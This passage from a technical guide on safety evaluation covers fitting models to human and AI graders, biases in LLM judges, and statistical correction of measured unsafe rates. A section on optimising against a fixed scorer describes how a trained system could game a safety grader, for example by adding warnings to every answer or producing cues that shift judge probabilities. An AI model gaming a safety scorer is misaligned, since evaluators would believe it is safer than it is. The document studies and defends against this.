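For predicting a typical expert's verdict, Armstrong suggests modelling at least five experts separately, perhaps ten, and adding more if their models differ substantially. One can then take the median of each weight. If five raters' weights on detail are 0.2, 1.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.4, the median is 1.5, and the rater who nearly ignores detail has little influence on it. The constant then has to be estimated again. Alternatively, one can keep all five models and average their predictions, which improved decisions in a simulated production system that Armstrong cites.

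Fitting one model directly to the panel's average score is simpler, but it has the drawbacks seen with Goldberg's clinicians. Every rater has to grade every response, and averaging leaves little noise for the model to remove. The main reason to model a panel's average is to predict it for responses the panel has no time to grade.

When raters form distinct camps, as in the invented panel divided over a cruel joke, an average is a poor target because it describes neither camp. Plotting each rater's fitted weights before pooling them will usually reveal such a split. The evaluators can then model each camp separately and report both results.

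## Results with language model judges and the errors that remain

Goldberg could compare 29 clinicians with models of themselves because he had their ratings, a regression fitted to those ratings alone, and the hospitals' diagnoses. No published study of safety grading appears to have made the same comparison for a model judge, though the literature is large and growing quickly, so one may exist. Outside safety, Cao and colleagues came close by modelling 19 judges, but the 82% match they reported measures how well the models predict the judges, not which is more accurate.

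### Rules extracted from two safety judges

Gajcin and colleagues came closest to a direct test by turning judges' verdicts into lists of rules. The judges were Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two small language models that label text as harmful or harmless. The method first explains single verdicts, as in the Minecraft example, then groups similar explanations and finds a common label for each group. The resulting rules apply to new texts and can reproduce the judge's mistakes, such as labelling a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful.

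The researchers compared the rules and the judges with the labels in seven harm datasets. They report two sets of results for the same method, one from the main comparison and one from a test of the method's components. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the rules were than the judge.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, main | Granite Guardian, component test | Llama Guard, main | Llama Guard, component test |
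|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | +2 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| BeaverTails | −10 | +9 | +2 | −7 |
| HarmBench | −1 | −7 | +5 | +2 |
| OpenAI moderation data | −1 | +7 | +6 | +19 |
| SafeRLHF | −3 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | −3 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| XSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XSTest is best ignored because the difference is exactly zero for both judges, for a competing method and in every robustness test, which looks more like a fault in the data than a series of ties. On the other six datasets, the judges were ahead in seven of the 12 main comparisons and the rules in five. In the component test, the rules were ahead in eight and the judges in two. The result for Granite Guardian on BeaverTails moved by 19 points between the main comparison and the component test, so a gap of a few points means little. The main text also doesn't describe a separate test set.

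Even a clear win for the rules would not have shown that removing noise helps. On the moderation data, the rules for Llama Guard disagreed with the judge on 43% of the texts in the main comparison, yet were six percentage points more accurate. This means the rules were right and the judge wrong on about 24.5% of the texts, and the reverse on about 18.5%. Noise could explain that much disagreement only if the judge were extraordinarily erratic, so the rules were mostly applying a different policy.

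The competing method, GELPE, is closer to a simple statistical model. It fits a decision tree to the words that most influenced the judge's verdicts, but single words seem to be poor features for harm. Its trees were 63 points less accurate than Granite Guardian on HarmBench and 78 points less accurate on SimpleSafetyTests. For Llama Guard, they were within two points of the judge's accuracy on three datasets but 17 to 33 points below it on three others.

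The rules' one apparent advantage was that unrelated text affected their accuracy less. When Gajcin and colleagues pasted such text before and after each message, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points on the moderation data and by 18 on HarmBench. The accuracy of its rules rose by four points on the moderation data and fell by one on HarmBench. Each test used only 100 texts, but the result fits the lens model, in which dropping an invalid part of a judge's policy improves accuracy.

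Outside safety, the best-known success is a correction for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a model judge's preferences between chatbots' answers, using the difference in length as one feature. They then predicted what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. The resulting ranking of chatbots correlated .98 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks them by people's votes, compared with .94 for the judge's raw preferences. The gain came from removing the effect of length on the judge's preferences, so it supports modelling a judge's policy but doesn't show that removing noise helps.

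### Systems fitted to human labels

Most published systems that resemble a fitted grader model learn from people's labels, not from the judge's verdicts. They can therefore correct a judge's bias as well as its noise, so their success doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

*LLM-Rubric* is the most thoroughly tested. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT help system, and a small network learned to predict each human annotator's satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4. The training data were 741 ratings of artificial conversations by 24 annotators. Thirteen of these annotators then held and rated 223 real conversations, with these results:

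| Prediction of satisfaction in real conversations | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The average training score, for every conversation | .82 | – |
| The language model's own answer on satisfaction | .90 | .14 |
| That answer, adjusted to each annotator | .78 | .21 |
| All nine answers, not adjusted to each annotator | .60 | .20 |
| All nine answers, adjusted to each annotator | .42 | .35 |
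| The same, plus the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions | .29 | .72 |

The language model's direct answer was worse than guessing the average. Adding the other eight questions helped, but the error figures in the table may overstate the improvement. On the artificial conversations, the system's error was .40 and its correlation with the ratings was also .40, while guessing the average gave an error of .82. A correlation of .40 leaves 84% of the variance unexplained, so the error should be at least .82 × √.84, or about .75. The reported error and correlation therefore can't both describe the same set of scores. The rise in correlation is the more cautious measure of the improvement.

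The last row of the table shows that the same kind of network predicted annotators' satisfaction much better when it was given their own answers to the eight questions instead of the language model's. This suggests that more of the error came from the language model's answers than from the formula that combined them. Some of the improvement may be a halo effect, because each annotator answered all nine questions about the same conversation.

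Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, start from a judge's written explanation and its score. They turn the explanation into an embedding and fit

new score = weights × embedding + w × judge's score + constant

to the training labels, with a penalty on large weights. If the explanation adds nothing, the regression can set its weights to zero and w to 1, which returns the judge's original score. If the judge always scores two points above people, the regression can learn a constant of −2. A model fitted to the judge's own scores would never find that correction.

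Sahoo and colleagues report that their regressions consistently outperformed the original judges on four datasets. The labels in two of these were human ratings, of summaries in one and answers in the other. In a third, the worse answer of each pair contained a deliberate flaw. The fourth, Nectar, uses rankings by GPT-4, so the regression learned to predict another model judge. None of the four is a safety dataset. The training sets had between 6,800 and 83,900 cases, far more than most evaluators could label.

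*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the gap between language model judges and people. The method assumes that each response has a hidden human preference score and that the judge departs from it by a weighted sum of measured properties. A positive weight on length, for example, would mean that the judge favours long answers more than people do. With six judges and two benchmarks, the method brought the judges' ratings closer to people's.

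In safety, *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) is the closest in form to a fitted grader model. A language model lists the harms and benefits that might follow from answering a request, and the system uses a weighted sum of these features to classify the request as safe or unsafe. It performed competitively on benchmarks labelled by researchers and annotators. This gives some support to the idea that weighted features can capture safety judgements, but it does not test whether a model of a judge outperforms the judge. The system also classifies requests, whereas a safety evaluation grades responses.

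### When a student surpasses its teacher

In machine learning, training a student model on labels from a teacher model is closely related to judgmental bootstrapping. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 responses. Its usual label is correct on 900 of them and wrong on the other 100, because it treats every mention of knives as unsafe. It also gives the opposite of its usual label at random 20% of the time. The teacher is then right on 80% of the 900 and 20% of the 100, for an accuracy of 74%. A student that learns the teacher's usual labels perfectly is right on all of the 900 and none of the 100, for an accuracy of 90%.

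The student is 16 points more accurate than its teacher, but it has kept all of the teacher's bias. Its accuracy on responses that mention knives has fallen from 20% to zero, which a comparison of overall accuracy would not show.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, mention related research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that strong students consistently outperformed their weak teachers. This is only loosely relevant to a fitted grader model such as a regression on four features, which has no information beyond the verdicts and the codes. A strong language model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on the teacher's labels, and it can use that knowledge to avoid some of the teacher's mistakes.

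### Why bias survives

Turning predicted probabilities into labels can make a bias worse, as it did for the student on knives. If a judge rates the longer of two equally safe responses as safer in 70% of runs, a fitted model that gives one label per pair labels the longer response safer every time. Keeping the predicted probability of .70 would leave the bias at its original size.

If length is left out of the features, the model can attribute its effect to other features that correlate with it. Suppose the judge's score rises by one point for each standard deviation of length and doesn't depend on detail, but length and detail correlate .6. A model fitted to detail alone gives detail a weight of .6 points per standard deviation, because detailed responses tend to be long. It is better to include length when fitting the model, then set it to the same value for every response when making predictions,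 as Dubois and colleagues did. Evaluators who do this must be confident that length is irrelevant. In safety grading it may not be, since a longer response has more room for instructions.

Some biases shift all of a judge's scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human ratings. Llama 3 8B scored 23.0 points higher than people on average, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 9.5 points higher. A model fitted to either judge would reproduce this upward bias. The judges' scores correlated .53 with each other but only .28 and .34 with people's, so checking one judge against the other would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

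A judge's prompt can create a bias of this kind. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge saw a few graded examples before it accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection did not have this effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation. Rerunning the judge with the same examples would not reveal the problem.

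Rescaling a judge's scores against human ones can correct a general shift, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found it unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small labelled set to match the judge's score distribution to the human one, so that a score at the judge's 90th percentile becomes the score at the human 90th percentile. Neither kind of rescaling changes the order of the responses, so a judge that ranks long responses too high will still do so afterwards.

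### Decision models that are consistent and biased

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff measured consistency and bias in the same judges. They compared eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, with seven ordinary model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Decision models aren't fitted to a judge's past verdicts. Most are language models that developers have retrained to output probabilities. But they give nearly the same answer every time at little cost, which is also the main attraction of a fitted grader model.

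Each judge chose between two answers, one of which was known to be better. The researchers then added a cue that should not matter, such as an emotional tone, a made-up citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. They also sent each original prompt twice. To measure the cue's effect beyond chance, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on resending from the share that changed with the cue. They counted a judge as biased in a test only if this effect was clearly above five percentage points. One of the 12 tests instead broke the reasoning in the better answer, so keeping the original verdict was the mistake.

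Every decision model was biased in at least three of the tests, and one was biased in eight. The table shows some of the judges. The accuracy figures are for user questions on a wide range of topics.

| Judge | Same verdict when resent | Average bias across tests (points) | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 4B (decision model) | 100% | 13.4 | 65% | 58% |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 100% | 11.2 | 75% | 68% |
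| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 98.2% | 10.9 | 78% | 71% |
| Solar Decide (decision model) | 90.5% | 7.8 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 11.3 | 76% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.4% | 9.3 | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.1% | 8.6 | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.4% | 8.7 | 65% | 64% |

Kev always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, yet it had the largest average bias of the eight decision models, so even a perfectly consistent judge can be biased. Solar had a low average bias, but noise in its verdicts left seven of its tests inconclusive, so it isn't necessarily the best choice. The two kinds of judge differed only modestly overall, with a median average bias of about 11.5 points for the decision models and 9.7 for the 2026 language model judges.

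The order of the answers biased all eight decision models, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. Swapping the order had an effect of 8 points for Jev and 24 for the worst model, compared with at most 6 for any of the 2026 language model judges. Retraining can apparently add a bias, too. After accounting for chance, claiming that a majority favoured an answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, but 26% and 27% of the verdicts of two decision models built on it.

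Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. But both answers in that test reached the correct conclusion, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have made the better answer less clear, so part of the drop could reflect sound judgement.

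A bias can also look like accuracy. The decision models tended to reject answers with made-up citations. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was in the better one. Evaluators testing a fitted model for such a bias should therefore add the cue to both safe and unsafe responses.

The models' own probabilities partly predicted which verdicts the cues would flip. In most tests, cues flipped 30% of verdicts given with a probability below .6, but only 3% of those above .9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts. These models can also cheaply judge each pair in both orders to remove the order effect, because a 2026 language model judge typically cost 37 times as much as they did.

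Passing doubtful cases to other judges is of limited help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models each judged 84 cases where Jev was confident and wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 matched Jev's, and the median of the three matched Jev's in 82 of the 84 cases. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, but neither a more consistent judge nor a small panel would catch the rest.

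### A rare fact that decides the case

Paul Meehl, who had set the task for Goldberg's clinicians, also gave the standard example of what a formula misses. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

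Safety grading also has "broken leg" cases, in which a rare fact missing from the model should decide the verdict. A response about cleaning products might score as harmless on every coded feature but recommend mixing two that produce a toxic gas. If only three of 1,000 responses contain something like this, a regression can't estimate a reliable weight for it. Testing on held-out requests won't reveal the gap either, since getting all three wrong lowers the match rate by just 0.3 percentage points. Such cases show up individually, when a grader repeatedly gives a verdict to which the model assigns a very low probability.

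Meehl, writing with Dawes and Faust in 1989, warned against letting people freely overrule the model when a case looks exceptional. Clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as CogSci Summaries quotes them, and accuracy is higher overall when people stick to the formula.

When labels are only safe or unsafe, overruling a correct prediction always makes it wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 responses, and 20 of those errors are true broken legs, cases with an unusual feature that the model doesn't account for. A reviewer who corrects all 20 but also overrules 60 correct predictions raises the number of errors to 140. If she may overrule only for reasons on a short list that the evaluators wrote in advance, she might make 25 changes, 18 of them right, which would reduce the number of errors to 89.

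These totals weight all errors equally. If missing a dangerous response is ten times as bad as a false alarm, changing "safe" to "unsafe" is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 11. Evaluators can therefore give reviewers more freedom to make that change than the reverse. They should record every change and check a sample against expert labels to see whether the exceptions were real.

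Software might help decide which cases to review. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each judge to predict whether its score will fall within a set distance of a human expert's. These models can identify types of response that the judge often gets wrong. They are less likely to catch cases where an unusual fact should change the judgement ("broken leg" cases), because such cases are rare in their training data too.

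### Responses from newer systems

A fitted grader model can also become less accurate when the systems under evaluation change. The model in the home alarm example was fitted to a record in which almost no refusals contained instructions, so it counts a refusal as strong evidence of safety. If a newer system often declines politely and gives the instructions anyway, the model will label many dangerous responses safe, even though the grader's policy has not changed.

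Singh and colleagues measured this kind of ageing in judges that learned from verified answers to mathematics problems. They trained nine judges, using three base models and three training methods. Each training or test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. The training pairs came from older, weaker models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while the test pairs came partly from newer, stronger models that solved 42% to 50%.

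All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This may be partly because strong models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the same test, so the outdated training data must also have contributed. These newer judges did fairly well on older answers, scoring from 3.3 points worse than the older judges to 2.1 points better. All the judges were also somewhat less accurate on problems they had not seen in training.

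These were large neural networks judging mathematics, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a regression on safety features. The effect was milder for *LLM-Rubric*, where moving from artificial to real conversations on the same topic lowered the correlation with the annotators' scores only from .40 to .35. Its developers had not tested it on new subjects.

Evaluators can detect ageing in the fitted model by having the original grader label a random sample of each new system's responses. If the model matched 85% of 800 held-out verdicts last year and matches 75% of 200 new ones, the drop is about three standard errors, or slightly less because responses to the same request are related. Evaluators should also check the codes, because when a new system's responses often combine features in ways that were rare in the fitting set, the predictions are extrapolations even if the match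 rate is still high.

The remedy is to refit the model on old and new verdicts together. Singh and colleagues found that continuing to train a judge on newer responses balanced performance on old and new responses better than training on either set alone. If a rater's policy has changed, combining her old and new verdicts would mix two standards, so she should first rejudge some of the old responses.

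### When developers optimise against a fixed scorer

A score becomes less trustworthy once people use it to choose or train the systems it measures, which is an example of Goodhart's law. *LLM-Rubric* lists this problem among its system's limitations and compares it to essay grading, where students have an incentive to write whatever the grading system rewards.

This can happen unintentionally. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model that are all equally safe, and the fitted grader model's average harmfulness score for each version is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The lowest of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.56 points below the true value, so a developer who picks the version with that score will report an improvement that does not exist.

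Training a system against the score can find and enlarge the formula's errors. The fitted model in the padlock example subtracts a point for a warning, so a system that learns to attach a warning to every answer lowers its score by up to a point per response without becoming any less dangerous. A human rater would probably tire of the warnings and start to ignore them, but the formula gives the same credit every time. This lack of noise may even make the weakness easier to learn.

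Cues can matter even when their effects are too small to change a verdict. In four of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, cues moved a typical decision model's probability by more than .10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its choice. An evaluator who looked only at the choices would miss these shifts, but a system trained with the probabilities as a reward could still learn to produce the cue.

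The clearest sign that a system has learned to satisfy the formula without becoming less harmful is a growing gap between the fitted model's scores and new judgements by people who had no part in building that model. For example, predicted harmfulness might fall from 4 to 2 during training while an expert panel's average stays at 4. Another sign is a sudden change in one feature, such as warnings appearing in 90% of responses, up from 20%.

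Developers can reduce the problem by using different scorers for training and final evaluation, and by withholding the evaluation scorer from anyone who trains or selects the systems. The two scorers should use different features and be built from different graders' judgements, because scorers with the same weaknesses would give high scores to the same tricks. Each time someone uses the final score to choose between systems, they also optimise against that scorer, so evaluators periodically need new requests and expert labels.

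## Choosing a method and reporting a safety result

A fitted grader model is one way to reduce the errors in single verdicts. Evaluators can also average repeated verdicts from the same grader, use a panel of different graders, or correct the overall result using expert labels for a sample of responses.

| Option | Main cost | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted grader model | A few hundred past verdicts, then feature coding for every new response | Noise, and unmodelled policy whether valid or not | Bias that the features capture |
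| Averaged repeats | Several gradings of every response | Most of the noise | All of the bias |
| Panel | One grading per member for every response | Much of the noise, and errors peculiar to one member | Errors that the members share |
| Correction with reference labels | Expert labels on several hundred responses or more | The effect of bias and noise on the overall rate | Wrong labels on individual responses |

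### Repeats, models and panels

Averaging a grader's repeats shrinks the noise and keeps the whole policy. Repeated verdicts correlate r with one another, where r is the repeatability. If single scores have a variance of 1, the earlier formula for correlated verdicts gives the average of k repeats a variance of

[1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k

The noise is unrelated to the reference scores, so averaging doesn't change the covariance with them. Dividing that covariance by the smaller standard deviation gives

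validity of k averaged repeats = ra × √(k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r])

In the lens model example, the repeatability was .75 and the fitted model's validity was .68. The grader's own validity was .63 when she noticed valid things that the features missed (C = .3) and .51 when she didn't (C = 0).

| Verdicts averaged | Single-verdict validity .63 | Single-verdict validity .51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .63 | .51 |
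| 2 | .67 | .55 |
| 3 | .69 | .56 |
| 5 | .70 | .57 |
| Unlimited | .73 | .59 |
| Fitted model instead | .68 | .68 |

For the better-informed grader, averaging three calls is enough to match the model. For the other grader, averaging more calls never gets past .59, because it preserves the stable quirks that the model drops. Evaluators need reference labels to tell which case applies. Without them, averaging repeated calls is the safer choice for a language model judge, since it can't discard anything valid.

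Repeated grading may not cost much more than using a fitted model, either. If a system gives four responses to a request, coding each response for detail and refusal takes eight calls, and coding the request for severity and intent takes two more, for a total of ten. Judging each response three times takes 12. The fitted model makes more sense when the grader is expensive. A toxicologist can't grade 10,000 responses three times, but a model fitted to several hundred of her verdicts can approximate her policy on the rest.

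The number of repeats needed depends on the case. Yagubyan found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. A majority of three matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts. On questions with flip rates below 10%, one verdict was enough to reach 90% and three to reach 95%. These figures describe how quickly votes settle on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

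Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how repeated votes affect a judge's accuracy. Their benchmark has 2,458 cases in which a judge decides whether a research report or a coding agent's transcript meets one stated requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions. They tested voting with six models on a fifth of the cases. Accuracy rose over the first three to five votes, more for coding than for research, and then hardly changed. More votes can't correct errors a judge makes consistently. Two common errors were accepting partial evidence as proof of the whole requirement and adding conditions that weren't in the requirement. A judge that makes either error will probably repeat it on most runs.

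They also tested checking several requirements in one call to save money, which anyone coding features might want to do. This made little difference to accuracy on research reports. On coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more.

A panel can correct some of the errors that repeats leave. If its members are about equally valid, the formula for repeats also gives the validity of their average, with r replaced by the average correlation between members. If five graders each have a validity of .51 and correlate at .5, their average has a validity of .66. With ten graders, it rises to .69. Errors that the members share limit this gain, and they made Kohli's nine judges equivalent to only about two independent ones.

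Peng and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Among three leading judges, the average overlap in errors was 16% for research and 21% for coding. If that means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, the errors correlated at roughly .2 to .25, and the three judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Accurate reference labels may have kept the overlap low, since wrong labels make judges look more alike. Two groups of people had labelled every case independently, and the researchers rechecked the 9.6% on which they disagreed. The mix of judges still matters, because a majority vote of these three would probably be too lenient on coding transcripts, where GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient.

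### What noise does to averages and to rates

When evaluators only want an average score over many responses, removing noise adds little precision. Suppose scores have a variance of 8, of which 2 is noise. The average of 1,000 scores then has a standard error of √(8/1,000), or 0.089 points. Eliminating all the noise would reduce it to √(6/1,000), or 0.077. Replacing the verdicts with the predictions of a regression fitted to them doesn't change the average if the regression includes a constant.

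Noise matters much more for scoring or ranking single responses. Suppose a judge's policy gives one response a 4 and another a 5. With a noise variance of 2, the difference between two single verdicts has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise is normally distributed, the judge will rank the two responses in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Averaging three verdicts on each response reduces this to about 19%.

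Noise in labels doesn't cancel in the same way. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses (2%) are unsafe, and a judge's usual verdict is always correct but 5% of its single verdicts flip at random. On average, the judge flags 19 of the unsafe responses and 49 of the 980 safe ones. That makes 68 flagged responses, so the measured unsafe rate is 6.8%, although the true rate is 2%. Flips in the two directions would cancel only if half of the responses were unsafe. Testing more responses would make the measured rate vary less, but its average would still be 6.8%.

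Most of the flagged responses are also safe (49 of 68, or 72%). False alarms are common among flagged items in real data too. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a check of a classifier that identified job advertisements offering remote work. The classifier flagged 26 of 1,000 advertisements, and nine of those 26 were not remote. About a third of its flags were therefore wrong, even though its false alarm rate was only 0.9%.

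Averaging a fitted model's predicted probabilities does not remove the inflation. In logistic regression with an unpenalised constant, the slope of the log loss with respect to that constant is the sum of the predicted probabilities minus the number of "unsafe" verdicts. This slope is zero at the best fit, so the average predicted probability over the fitting set equals the share of "unsafe" verdicts, 6.8%.

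Turning the probabilities into labels can cause the opposite error. Suppose the features pick out 100 responses that contain 15 of the 20 unsafe ones. The judge flags 95% of those 15 and 5% of the other 85, so the model predicts a probability of .185 for this group. For the other 900 responses, it predicts .055. Neither reaches .5, so the model labels all 1,000 responses safe and the reported rate is zero. With this judge, a cut-off of .5 finds unsafe responses only if the features isolate a group in which at least half are unsafe.

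Repeated votes work well in this example. If the flips are independent, a majority of three votes is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the measured rate falls to 2.7%. A majority of five lowers it further, to 2.1%. But this depends on the false alarms being random. If the judge flags the same 49 safe responses on every run, the majority vote will flag them too.

### Correcting the rate

Reference labels can correct for false alarms of both kinds, random and consistent. The evaluators need two error rates. The detection rate is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader labels unsafe, and the false alarm rate is the share of truly safe ones that the grader labels unsafe. Then

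observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (.068 − .05) ÷ (.95 − .05) = .018 ÷ .90 = .02, which recovers the true 2%.

The statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Its formula is for the share of correct responses, so anyone using it for an unsafe rate has to swap the roles of the two labels. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the correction.

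The error rates have to come from expert labels, because a repeat study can't detect consistent mistakes. When unsafe responses are rare, the false alarm rate needs the most care. If the evaluators estimated it at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would rise from 2.0% to 3.1%, and at 6% it would fall to 0.9%. Underestimating the detection rate by five points would raise the corrected rate only to 2.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for a related method. At a true rate of 2%, a small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate causes 49 times as much error as an equal mistake in the detection rate.

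The correction is unreliable for very rare events. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when true cases are about one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless false alarms are almost absent. At that rate, the judge in the example would flag about 5.1% of responses, and a random dip to 4.9% would produce a negative estimate.

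The formula also fails when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer transactions, points out that without human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. The same applies to a fitted model whose cut-off leaves every unsafe response unflagged. Its detection and false alarm rates are both zero, so the formula divides by zero.

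### Intervals from reference labels

A corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluators tested a limited number of responses and because they estimated the error rates from a limited number of expert labels. Lee and colleagues combine the two. In its simplest form, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + t² × d(1 − d) ÷ m₁] ÷ (d − f)²

where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, f the false alarm rate and d the detection rate. The judge labels n responses, and the experts label m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe ones. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make it more accurate for small samples.

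Judge verdicts are cheap, so n can be large, but increasing n shrinks only the first term. Once n is large, narrowing the interval further requires more expert labels or a better judge.

If experts have labelled a random sample, the evaluators could also ignore the judge and use the experts' labels alone. A third option, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

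estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the experts call 2.2% of the sample unsafe, and the judge flags 7.2% of the sample but 6.8% of the other responses. The sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe responses, so the estimate should come down a little. The best value of the weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. Here it is about .28, which gives an estimate of 2.1%. The original version of the method sets λ = 1, which here would add enough noise from the judge to make the result less precise than the experts' labels alone. PPI++ refines the method by choosing λ from the data.

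The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a judge whose verdicts flip 5% of the time. It assumes 10,000 judge verdicts and expert labels on another 1,000 randomly chosen responses.

| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±0.9 | ±2.8 |
| Rate correction | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| PPI++ | ±0.8 | ±1.5 |

The judge's verdicts are very useful when the true rate is 30%, but at 2% the rate correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's errors. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge flips 5% of verdicts, the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from expert labels alone only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels there, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough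 to do so on an easier benchmark.

Even PPI++ gains little at 2%. However many verdicts the judge supplies, PPI++ can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', which here is .25. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation should be at least .4 for a judge to be worthwhile, and that a judge below .2 is too poor to use. His software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

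Lee and colleagues' rate correction still works if the experts' set contains a larger share of unsafe responses than the evaluation, whereas PPI++ needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of the same evaluation. Evaluators using the rate correction can therefore reuse an older set or add unsafe responses to a new one, provided the judge's error rates are the same on that set as in the evaluation. If they add blatant cases, they will overestimate the judge's detection rate.

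#### Deciding whether a system passes

Sometimes an evaluation only needs to show whether the unsafe rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that keeps the risk of passing an unsafe system near a chosen level, such as 5%. The test first converts the limit into the rate the judge would report at that limit. For a limit of 5% and the judge in the example, that is .05 + .90 × .05, or 9.5%. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for sampling error in the judge's rate and in both estimated error rates.

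With 10,000 verdicts and expert labels on 980 safe and 20 unsafe responses, the threshold is about 8.2%, so a system with an observed rate of 6.8% passes. With only 100 safe and 20 unsafe labelled responses, the threshold is about 6.0%, and the same system fails. It would have failed in both cases if the raw 6.8% had been compared with the 5% limit. Using the raw rate can also pass a system that should fail, which is the more dangerous mistake. If a judge has no false alarms but misses half of the unsafe responses, a system with a true rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of 4% and pass.

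Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF safety data. It kept false passes near the intended 5%, but methods based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the systems that deserved to pass. Their condition for when a judge helps agrees with the table. The example judge would be less useful than the expert labels alone at a true rate of 2% and a limit of 5%, but it would help at a true rate of 20% and a limit of 25%. They caution that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. They also require evaluators to choose the judge on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the labelled set makes its error rates look too low.

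All these methods treat the expert labels as correct. If the experts wrongly flag 1% of safe responses and the true rate is 2%, the estimate will be about 3%, even if its interval is narrow.

#### Spending expert labels where they help most

For rare harms, the best use of a fitted model may be to choose which responses the experts see. Suppose its predictions divide 10,000 responses into 1,000 that look risky, of which 15.5% are unsafe, and 9,000 that don't, of which 0.5% are. The overall rate is 2%. If the experts label 500 from each group, the evaluators weight the two groups' rates by their true sizes:

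.1 × .155 + .9 × .005 = .02

The margin of error is about ±0.6 points, compared with ±0.9 for 1,000 labels chosen at random. The experts also see about 80 unsafe responses instead of 20, which makes it easier to learn what goes wrong.

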